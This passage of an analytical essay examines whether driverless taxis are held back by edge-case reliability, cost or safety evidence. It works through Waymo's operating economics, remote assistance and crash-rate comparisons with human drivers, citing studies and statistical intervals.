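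A new situation also doesn't always cause a failure. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that some rare cases are easy even for a system that never saw them in development. Testers can avoid part of this problem by counting kinds of failure instead of kinds of situation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) does this for AI systems in general, with a bound that stays valid when testers check the results as they go and decide when to stop.

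Koopman's example also assumes that fixing one surprise does nothing to prevent others. If each of the thousand fixes also prevented 50 similar surprises that had not yet occurred, about half the surprises would disappear and the car would go two million miles between them. Even if the car never improved beyond one surprise per million miles, it could still be safer than a human driver if very few of those surprises hurt anyone.

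### Seeing, understanding and knowing when to ask

Some perception failures come from the limits of sensors. Sun on fresh snow can blind a camera, falling snow can clutter a lidar scan, and a person under the car may be out of view of every sensor. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* gives the example of a mostly hidden pedestrian, whom a system with a single type of sensor may be unable to learn to detect, however much data it has. Other failures come from gaps in the training data. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes his team's finding that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its makers had not trained it in rain or near construction sites.

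More sensors and more varied data can solve many of these problems, but they help less when a car identifies every object correctly and still misunderstands the scene. Koopman's example is a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, and the car should stop and then go. If the person is holding the pole up, they are probably a construction worker, and the car should wait until they turn the sign to "slow". The car should ignore a stop sign printed on a pupil's T-shirt. Similarly, three traffic cones may close a lane or may have been left behind after the work finished. On American freeways, police sometimes run a "traffic break", weaving a patrol car slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. A self-driving car could track the patrol car perfectly and still mistake it for a bad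 driver and try to overtake.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and poorly on others. He cites a Tesla that failed to recognise a person carrying a stop sign in the middle of a road. He thinks machines need explicit reasoning about objects and people in addition to learned patterns, and that more data alone won't supply it, but he does not conclude that machines can't drive. Brooks puts more weight on the social side of driving. Drivers and pedestrians negotiate with glances and small movements, and when a delivery van blocks a one-way street, the drivers behind it may have to agree to break a rule.

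A car could get by without interpreting every situation correctly if it could always detect when it had failed to, because it could then slow down and call a remote assistant. Koopman regards this detection as the weak point. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar cases, so a car may drive on when it should call for help. Human drivers in unfamiliar situations often sense that something is wrong and slow down while they work it out. A car's call may also come too late, since an assistant can need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and after a power cut hundreds of cars might call at once.

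Koopman concludes that driverless taxis are not viable for general use without remote assistants, and that catching enough edge cases to accept the remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. The claim about assistants is well supported, since the companies employ them, but the forecast is a personal judgement. He counts anything under-represented in training as an edge case, and says that any mistake a car makes without an equipment fault is one by definition. This definition guarantees that edge cases are the core problem, however often unusual situations arise overall.

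### Why people underestimate the difficulty

None of the examples above would seem hard to a competent driver. Hans Moravec, another roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, described this pattern in 1988. Engineers, he observed, found it fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very difficult to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has built the machinery for seeing and moving into animals' brains, where it works without conscious effort. Calculation and formal logic are recent, so people find them hard and assume that they are hard in general. Karpathy similarly points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so it cannot have learned to run by trial and error.

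Moravec's observation explains why so many people expected driving to be easy for a machine once it could play chess, but it can't show that driving is still unsolved. He was describing the computers of the 1980s, and machine vision has improved enormously since engineers began training large neural networks around 2012.

At a 2014 conference in Detroit, Steven Shladover, a research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that American drivers cause one fatal crash in about 3.3 million hours of driving and one injury in about 64,400 hours, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Face Serious Roadblocks, Experts Say*. To match the fatal crash rate, software would have to drive day and night for an average of more than 370 years between fatal crashes. Shladover called building such software a "superhard problem".

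He also estimated that full automation is ten orders of magnitude harder for cars than for airliners, because a car has to track far more vehicles, react faster and cost less. This estimate deserves less weight. The four factors that IEEE Spectrum lists add up to nine orders of magnitude, and one of them, acceptable cost, is a different kind of obstacle. Multiplying the factors also assumes that 100 times less time to react makes a problem 100 times harder. Shladover expected totally automated vehicles to take "many decades". Driverless taxis reached the public much sooner, but only in limited areas. The panel had anticipated such limits. When an audience member asked why Google and Nissan were promising self-driving cars by 2017 or 2018, the panel suggested that they must mean cars that drive themselves in many conditions but not all.

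### The reply that learned systems generalise

The heavy-tail argument is strongest against a car whose engineers handle each situation separately, and by 2021 some engineers wanted to stop building cars that way. In *Autonomy 2.0* (2021), Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, who worked on self-driving at Lyft, described an industry in which neural networks recognised objects but people still wrote the rules for choosing a path. Each new situation needed new rules or new weights on old ones, and moving to another city could take person-years of adjustment.

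Jain and colleagues proposed to learn the whole system from recordings of human driving. In such an end-to-end system, engineers can use the error in the final path to adjust every stage together, from the sensors to the steering. But a car that copies people is known to drift slightly from the path a person would have taken, end up in situations no human demonstrator encountered, and make bigger errors there. They therefore wanted to train the car in a simulator built from real recordings, where its mistakes would have consequences and other road users would react to it.

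If this works, engineers no longer need to write a rule for each rare case. A system that has learned how people respond to obstacles in general might cope with a mattress on the road, even if it has never seen one. Jain and colleagues still expected to need hundreds of millions of miles of recordings to capture the long tail of rare cases, and they listed detecting never-before-seen cases as an open question.

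Patel put a stronger version of this reply to Karpathy. He suggested that self-driving took so long because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense from nothing, whereas today's large models come with both. A model trained on internet text and images can already interpret, to some extent, what a person waving at traffic wants. Karpathy only partly agreed, saying that large models are more general but still fallible, and that he didn't know how much they provide without extra engineering.

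Waymo uses such models. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in George and Dolgov's *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (2024) that bigger models generalise better, and that Waymo trains very large ones and then compresses them to run on the car. He also said that combining an end-to-end model with a vision-language model gives "a great demo, like almost out of the box", but is not enough to remove the driver. He thought the really hard problems were in the "remaining 0.0001%", or one case in a million. Dolgov had a commercial reason to say so, since rivals were promoting simpler end-to-end systems. But Karpathy, who worked for a competitor, located the difficulty in the same place.

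Simulation could supply some of the missing cases. By August 2024 Waymo had driven about 15 million miles without a driver and tens of billions of miles in simulation, where its engineers can turn one strange event into thousands of variations. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies on unusual driving cases, 87 of which tried to identify or generate such cases. Koopman objects that a simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. Models that invent scenes weaken this objection, but Dolgov acknowledged that engineers still have to know how often an invented scene occurs in reality.

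Waymo's expansion is indirect evidence that its software generalises. In February 2025 Shimanuki and colleagues listed driverless taxis in three cities, and by November 2026 newspapers counted 15. That pace would have been very expensive if Waymo had needed to spend years rewriting its rules for each city. But Waymo chooses its cities, maps them and keeps remote assistants on duty, so its expansion doesn't show how well the software would drive without help in an unfamiliar place.

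Research on whether a driving model can work in a new city without local training has produced mixed results. Wayve, a British company that builds end-to-end systems, reported in 2025 on what it had learned from driving in 500 cities. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) credit Wayve with showing that a large model can do this if the city resembles those in its data. They say the model still needs recordings of local drivers where traffic behaves very differently.

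Wang and colleagues then tried to do without the recordings. They trained a driving model to copy human drivers in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in 42% of the test scenes. They then built practice scenes from a lane map of Singapore and basic facts such as speed limits, and filled them with copies of the model, which learned by driving among one another. Each copy gained a point for reaching its goal, lost three-quarters of a point for colliding or leaving the road, and was also penalized for straying too far from human habits. After this practice, the success rate was between 87% and 94%, depending on which version they selected. A model trained to copy 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore succeeded in only 55%.

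The experiment shows that a car can learn much of what is distinctive about a city from its map. The gains came mostly from staying on the road, with failures that involved leaving it falling from 36% of scenes to 0.9%. But the model improved much less when Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of practice on Boston's streets and then tested it in Singapore. They concluded that such learning is largely specific to each city.

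The results are also far from the reliability that driverless service requires. After practice, about 0.7% of the nine-second scenes still ended in a failure involving a collision, or roughly one for every 21 minutes of simulated driving. The simulator also gave the cars the location of everything, so they did not have to perceive their surroundings themselves. Wang and colleagues say that cars trained this way may still fail on rare real-world events, and they do not claim that their method is ready for use.

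End-to-end learning may also make individual faults harder to repair. An engineer can find and change a bad rule, but faulty behaviour in a neural network is spread across millions of numbers. Koopman suspects, though he calls it speculation, that this is why retraining sometimes fails to fix a known fault, as when a school district tried to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. A better test of generalisation would compare how often cars need help per mile during their first months in a company's second city and in its fifteenth. If learned systems generalise as their advocates hope, the cars should need much less help in the fifteenth city, even if its streets are just as difficult.

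## The case that cost sets the pace

People who think cost sets the pace accept that driverless cars work and are legal in many places, but they think fleets stay small because an extra car costs more than it earns. Operators have to pay for the cars and their sensors, a map of the city, a depot where staff clean and charge the fleet, and someone to respond whenever a car needs help.

Karpathy, who described the march of nines, has made this case too. In the 2025 interview that Strange Cosmos quotes, he said that Waymo had very few cars, roughly speaking "because they're not economical". He meant both the money sunk into the whole enterprise and the cost of running each car. This was an informed guess, since he added that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo.

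Strange Cosmos instead takes the same small fleet as a sign that Waymo has not solved driving. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, yet in August 2025 it had only about 2,000 cars in commercial service. But Waymo would also have kept its fleet small if the cars drove well and lost money on every ride. To choose between the two explanations, we need to know what a ride costs.

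### A ride with a driver and a ride without one

A ride-hailing driver supplies a car, cleans it, refuels it and goes home when business is slow. A company that removes the driver has to buy the car and hire people to clean and refuel it. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, describes the mess some Waymo passengers leave when no driver is there to deter them. Delivery robots need similar care, and in *CostNav* (2025) one operator describes how its staff clean and test its robots every morning.

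Waymo does not publish its cost per ride, so any comparison needs assumptions. The example below uses figures from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reported that 3,000 cars were providing about 400,000 rides and driving about 4 million miles a week in February 2026. That is about 19 rides a day per car and about ten miles per ride, including miles without a passenger. The example estimates the ordinary costs of a car with the 2024 US business mileage rate of 67 cents a mile, which *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) also cites. The sensor price of $20,000 per car is an unsigned estimate from the website Live in the Future and could be badly wrong.

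| Cost per ride | Human driver | Driverless | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, energy, upkeep and basic insurance | $6.70 | $6.70 | Ten miles at 67 cents; assumed equal for both |
| Driver's time | $12.50 | – | Assumed: half an hour (20 mph) at $25 an hour |
| Remote assistance | – | $0.74 | 70 assistants on duty day and night, from Waymo; assumed $25 an hour |
| Sensors | – | $0.58 | $20,000, from Live in the Future; assumed five-year life |
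| Cleaning and charging staff | – | $1.31 | Assumed: one paid hour per car per day at $25 |
| Total | $19.20 | $9.33 | Leaves out mapping, depots, engineers and management |

On these assumptions, the driverless ride costs about half as much. The first row is the least certain, because a driverless taxi's costs differ from an ordinary car's. In *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, McKinsey expects robotaxis to have lower depreciation and financing costs per mile than private cars, because they drive many more miles. It also expects them to have much higher operating costs, partly because their sensors need regular checks and recalibration.

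Insurance could also cost more or less for driverless cars than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study that counted 11 third-party claims in 25.3 million Waymo miles, about 90% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. But insurers have little evidence to use when a company enters a new city, and each software release may change the risk. Even in four cities where Waymo already operated, Jang's model gave a city's own crash record a weight of only 12% to 46% and drew the rest of its estimate from the combined record. Insurers may respond to this uncertainty by charging more than the claims justify.

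Idle time adds to the cost of each ride. Live in the Future puts a fully equipped Ojai, Waymo's newest model, at roughly $75,000. Spread over five years, that is $41 a day whether or not anyone rides, or $2.16 a ride at 19 rides a day and $5.14 at eight. A car also earns nothing while it charges. The Los Angeles Times reports that drivers in San Diego County complain about Waymo's cars occupying public charging stations, so the company may not have enough chargers of its own there.

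Mapping a city costs about the same for a small fleet as for a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that mapping a city and starting service there costs $10 million. In the first year, that adds $14 to the cost of each ride with a fleet of 100 cars as busy as Waymo's, but only $1.44 with 1,000 cars.

Costs like these seem to dominate Waymo's finances. If Waymo accounted for half of its Alphabet division's $2.05 billion loss in the third quarter of 2026 and provided 500,000 rides a week, it lost almost $160 per ride. That is far more than cars, cleaners and remote assistants could plausibly cost, and research and expansion presumably make up most of the difference.

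Waymo's average fare appears to exceed the direct cost of a ride, which counts against the view that cost keeps fleets small. ThePricer, a consumer website, puts that fare at $19.69 in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2025. If an extra ride brings in that much and costs $9.33, the difference helps pay for engineers and maps, so Waymo's losses are a reason to grow faster. Cost explains a small fleet only if the true direct cost of a ride is higher than the fare, or if there are too few passengers for an extra car.

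### What remote assistants do

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants give information or advice, for instance about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer or brake the trucks.

Waymo's letter gives a similar account. Its assistants do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could carry on by itself, and an answer takes seconds on average. An assistant may check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggestion, and Waymo says the car settles the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers. A more senior team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. That team can also move a stopped car onto the shoulder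 of a fast road at 2 mph, though Waymo said it had never done so outside training.

Tesla allows more. Its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph when every other option has failed.

Remote help can also go wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus whose stop sign was out. Some stopped cars need a person on the spot. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that in many of the incidents it examined, emergency workers had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. The public pays for that labour, which is also a cost of driverless service.

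Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its latest disclosed figures, from 17 February 2026. But many of those cars are parked or charging at any moment. At an assumed average of 20 mph, the fleet drove for about 200,000 hours a week while the assistants worked 11,760 hours, so each hour of assistance supported about 17 hours of driving. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines.

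We also can't tell from the ratio how often the cars request help. Seventy assistants who are busy half the time could answer one request for every two miles the fleet drives if each request takes ten seconds, or one for every 11 miles if each takes a minute. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their assistants step in. Waymo said requests per mile had fallen materially but gave no numbers.

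### How weak reliability becomes a wage bill

Each assistant's hour has to be paid for out of fares, so the cost per ride is:

assistance cost per ride = hourly wage × assistants on duty × 168 hours ÷ rides per week

Seventy assistants at $25 an hour cost the 74 cents a ride shown in the table. If the cars needed ten times as much help, Waymo would need 700 assistants, and the cost would rise to $7.35. At about 1,000 assistants, or one for every three cars, a driverless ride would cost as much as one with a human driver. If every moving car needed an assistant's full attention, Waymo would be paying the equivalent of a driver's full wage for each one, and the sensors and cleaning staff would make the ride more expensive than an ordinary taxi.

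A company in that position might say that its cars work and are merely too expensive to run. Its accounts would support this, but the remedy would be better software. Better software would also remove the need for a safety employee who rides in the car. Live in the Future's *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday* estimates that such an employee costs Tesla 46 cents a mile, more than the car, its insurance, electricity and maintenance combined.

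Trucking leaves less room for such costs. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites an industry report that put drivers at 40.2% of the average marginal cost of a truck-mile in 2022. The driver's time is 65% of the cost in the taxi example, so a truck operator has a smaller saving to spend on sensors and support staff.

Karpathy suspected that the companies had only moved the driver to "somewhere where you can't see them". Figures Waymo published four months later suggest that he was mostly wrong about Waymo. If one hour of assistance supports 17 hours of driving, most of the driver's labour has disappeared, at least on the streets where Waymo has chosen to operate.

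### What cheaper cars change

In May 2026, Waymo introduced the Ojai, a van-like taxi built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. It costs less to build and equip than the Jaguar and has 13 cameras instead of 29, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). Waymo says it is also easier to clean and maintain. The company has not published a price, according to OKDIARIO's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi arrives in Los Angeles*. Live in the Future estimates that the sensors on the original Jaguars cost $150,000 per car. If so, cutting that to $20,000 saves about $3.75 a ride over five years, which is useful but much less than the driver's wage.

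If the price of cars was the main thing holding Waymo back, its fleet should grow much faster with the cheaper Ojai, but it is too early to tell. Waymo launched the Ojai with about 100 vehicles and had around 300 in commercial service by August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). The company eventually wants tens of thousands of driverless taxis built each year.

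Waymo does not seem to lack the money to buy them. It borrowed $5 billion in October 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, enough for more than 60,000 Ojais at the estimated price. A shortage of factory capacity, depots or passengers could still slow it down. FutureSearch points out that Alphabet reported 500,000 weekly rides in July, the same figure as a quarter earlier. But one flat quarter is weak evidence about demand, especially since Waymo had suspended freeway trips in May.

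### Why adoption may be slow even when a technology works

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a broader explanation in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that adoption is slowest in high-stakes work, where mistakes are expensive and organisations have to test a system, retrain staff and change their safety procedures before they can rely on it.

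Much of this applies to driverless taxis, which would take time to deploy even if someone delivered a perfect car tomorrow. Fire departments have to learn how to move a stalled car, and insurers need claims from a city before they can set a sensible premium there. A company also has to expand in stages, because it can discover rare failures only by driving more miles.

But driverless taxis require less change from their customers than most high-stakes AI does. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic system may have to change the work of hundreds of doctors and nurses, whereas a passenger only has to open a different app. Waymo also controls the software, the fleet and the service, so it can change its own procedures without persuading thousands of separate organisations. Its rides grew tenfold in two years, but its 4 million miles a week are still less than 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion miles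 Americans drive each year. Both the rapid growth and the small share are compatible with a process that takes decades.

### Whether cost is a separate obstacle

One could object that cost is just a result of the first two obstacles. Waymo pays remote assistants because its cars sometimes fail to understand a scene, and it pays for detailed maps and extra sensors for similar reasons. Spending on lawyers, permits and high insurance premiums comes from law and politics. On this view, hardly any cost obstacle will be left once engineers and legislators have removed the first two.

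The objection is right about some of the spending, including much of the research that Alphabet's losses pay for, but not about the rest. A fully competent car in a state with ideal laws would still need tyres, electricity and someone to clean the seats, and it would still stand idle at four in the morning. In the worked example, remote assistance makes up only 8% of the direct cost of a driverless ride. Cheaper batteries or faster cleaning could put more driverless cars on the road without any advance in perception or change in the law.

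Slow expansion for the sake of safety is harder to classify. Strange Cosmos quotes Waymo's Dolgov as saying that the real challenge is "building confidence that the technology can reliably manage any situation", not technical capability. Waymo's software might already be good enough for a city it has never served, but nobody could know that without many miles of driving there. Waymo would then lack evidence, which takes money and time to gather even when the car needs no improvement and no law prevents it from operating.

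## Whether driverless cars already crash less than people

The argument that the obstacles are political depends on evidence from the cities where Waymo has driven longest. Waymo has plenty of that evidence, though it may have none about a city it has never served. Crash records are the best test available, although they leave out failures that cause no crash.

### Waymo's record up to June 2026

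By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The count includes crashes that someone else caused and injuries to people outside the car.

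If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% cut, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes and Waymo's cars had about three. Waymo's percentages for each city imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. The same arithmetic gives the other counts in this table. The intervals account only for chance and treat the human figures as exact.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
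|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Three crashes are few enough that luck could have affected the count a good deal. Crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern for rare events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the true average for Waymo's cars over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, the chance of three or fewer would be 2.5%, and if it were 0.6, the chance of three or more would also be 2.5%. Any average between 0.6 and 8.8 is therefore reasonably consistent with three crashes. Those limits are about 1% and 15% of 58, which gives a reduction of 85% to 99%.

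The calculation could fail if crashes came in clusters, as they might after a faulty software release, but recent months show no sign of this. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over about 220 million miles, a 94% reduction. Those figures imply three serious crashes in total, the same number as 50 million miles earlier, so the cars apparently had none in between. Human drivers would have had about eight over that distance.

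The human figures come from billions of miles of driving, so chance hardly affects them, but Waymo could have calculated them wrongly. The figure of 58 would have to be more than six times too high for three crashes to be consistent with no improvement. Smaller errors would shrink Waymo's advantage without removing it.

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require it to file. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there.

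The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A Waymo that hits a private car after driving 100 miles has the same crash rate as those two drivers. Comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make it wrongly appear to crash twice as often.

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and sorted the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries (95% interval 87% to 99%). In Waymo's newer data, covering 271.3 million miles, its cars had 15 such crashes where human drivers would have had 404.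 This is also a 96% reduction, with a narrower interval of 94% to 98%.

In the newer data, Waymo's cars did less well on rear-end crashes. They had 88 that caused injuries, against 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48%. The reductions were larger for injury crashes with pedestrians (seven against 93) and cyclists (nine against 65). A car can avoid most intersection crashes by obeying the lights and watching every direction at once, but it can do less to stop a distracted driver from hitting it from behind.

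### Evidence from insurers

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. Jang's figure of 11 liability claims in 25.3 million miles comes from a study by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re. Nine claims were for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88% and 92% fewer than would be expected from human drivers over the same distance. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be from about 70% to 99%.

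A liability claim normally means that someone blames the insured driver, so claims come closer than crash counts to measuring fault. But Waymo's record could still get worse, because injured people sometimes claim months or years later. The record could also overstate Waymo's fault, because a rich company may attract claims that nobody would bring against a private motorist.

Di Lillo and colleagues also tested whether Waymo's advantage came from having newer cars. They compared its claims with those of people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which can brake automatically in an emergency. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

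The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that has not completed peer review, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. IIHS paid for the work, but the mileage figures came from Waymo, and two of the researchers had earlier worked with Waymo staff on a checklist of good practice for such studies.

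Until 2025, driverless car companies had to report almost any contact, even incidents people don't call the police about, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Out of 372 driverless Waymo incidents, they answered yes for 25 and maybe for 39.

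Teoh and colleagues counted both groups, 64 crashes in all. Human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance, so Waymo had 68% fewer, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction would have been 88% if they had counted only the 25 clear cases, but Waymo would have appeared to crash 83% more often than human drivers if they had counted all 372 incidents. Claims about minor crashes therefore depend almost entirely on which ones people count. Injury crashes are harder to exclude by definition, and the study found 81% fewer of them, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

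Their results for San Francisco are less impressive. Waymo's cars had 35% fewer reportable crashes there, but allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 58%. Much of the difference from Waymo's own results comes from the crash rates used for human drivers, as this table shows. Waymo raises its human rate for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. The middle column removes that adjustment.

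| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's, police-reported only | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. Theirs covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars were then driving mainly in San Francisco itself. Waymo's figure is probably closer to the risk on the streets its cars use, because it reflects where they drive. But more than half of the 58 serious crashes in its human benchmark come from San Francisco. If that city's figure for serious crashes were also 3.6 times too high, the human total would be about 35. Waymo's three serious crashes would then be 91% fewer, with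 an interval of 75% to 98%.

### What kinds of crash driverless cars have

Calculating crash rates requires mileage, which most driverless companies do not publish. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided this problem by asking whether automated driving systems (ADS) have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang collected 2,450 incidents from every company that reports to the federal government. The comparison used only the 828 from 2021 to 2024, the years for which a national sample of human crashes existed, and focused on incidents with no driver aboard.

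Two kinds of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on which incidents Jang counted. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%. This agrees with the reductions at intersections that Kusano and colleagues found, but it can't show that driverless cars crash less, because doubling the number of crashes of every kind would leave the shares unchanged.

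The rear-end crashes are more informative. Human drivers are as likely to hit the car in front as to be hit from behind. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, with an interval of 5 to 23. Driverless cars could also produce this ratio by braking abruptly and causing other drivers to hit them. But in Teoh and colleagues' data, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, which counts against this explanation for Waymo. Chance could account for that difference, but there is no sign of an increase.

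Jang's evidence has a weakness that also affects other studies of these reports. A language model classified most of the crashes from the companies' own descriptions, and it chose the right crash type only 74% of the time. Its classifications also tended to follow the companies' accounts. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them as such. Jang therefore calculated the rear-end ratio from the recorded contact points instead.

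### Which way the remaining errors run

The comparison favors Waymo partly because its cars have no driver to injure, and often no passengers. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Driverless crashes injure someone less often than human crashes do, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference. They can't account for all of Waymo's advantage, because its airbag figures show the same 82% reduction, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

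Waymo also does much of its driving on slow streets. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with about 8% of human crashes. Low-speed crashes injure fewer people. Waymo's weighting by area only partly corrects for this, because the same neighbourhood can have both fast avenues and quiet side streets.

The count of three serious crashes may be too low. Waymo requests a police report only if it has already told the federal agency that the injury was serious or fatal, so it could miss a case that it rated moderate and the police rated serious. It also lists the severity as unknown if the police report does not arrive in time. Three missed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

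The company also reports its own mileage, but if it had exaggerated the figure by a tenth, the true crash rate would be only about a tenth higher than reported. Hiding injury crashes would be difficult, because victims, police and insurers also know about them. It would also be risky. In 2024 federal regulators announced a consent order with Cruise, a driverless taxi company then owned by General Motors, for failing to report a crash fully.

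Drunk and distracted drivers raise the average human crash rate. They belong in the comparison if we want to know whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent injuries. But full competence means matching a competent human, and Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers must be smaller. We can't say how much smaller, because nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. If they had serious crashes at half the average rate, they would have had 29 over the distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo's three would be 90% fewer.

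Bad weather probably matters less to the comparison in these cities. If Waymo withdraws its cars during storms while people keep driving, the crash figure for human drivers includes risks that Waymo's cars avoid. But only about 5% of human crashes in the IIHS sample happened on wet roads.

Other errors make Waymo look worse than it is. Its benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags don't adjust for crashes that people did not report, so the human rates may be too low. Its benchmark for all injuries does adjust for them. That adjustment could be too large in some cities, but removing it would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to 74%. Waymo's cars may also drive more at night than people do, when crashes are more frequent. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. The benchmark can't correct for this because the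 official mileage figures are annual averages.

The most damaging assumptions are that the San Francisco benchmark is 3.6 times too high, that competent drivers have half the average rate of serious crashes, and that Waymo's cars had six serious crashes instead of three. If all three were true, competent drivers would have had about 17 serious crashes, and Waymo would still have had 65% fewer, with an interval of about 24% to 87%. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain, but Waymo's cars very likely have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets they serve.

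### Why deaths are harder to judge

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not yet driven far enough. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, only about three people would have died over the distance Waymo's cars have covered.

The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so Teoh and colleagues' data provide a closer comparison. In four of Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of driving off the freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle in a crash separately, as Waymo does. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Six may be too many for Waymo's routes, since human drivers in those areas also use faster roads.

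Any fatal crashes that Waymo counted must be among its three serious ones. Drivers who average six fatal crashes over this distance would have none only about once in 400 times, so luck would be an unlikely explanation if none of the three crashes killed anyone. The same drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so luck would be quite possible if all three were fatal.

A clean record over a short distance proves very little. Up to March 2026, Waymo had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where it estimated that human drivers would have had about 1.2. They would have had none about 30% of the time. Statisticians use a simple rule, the rule of three, to find how much a clean record does prove:

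highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ miles driven without an event

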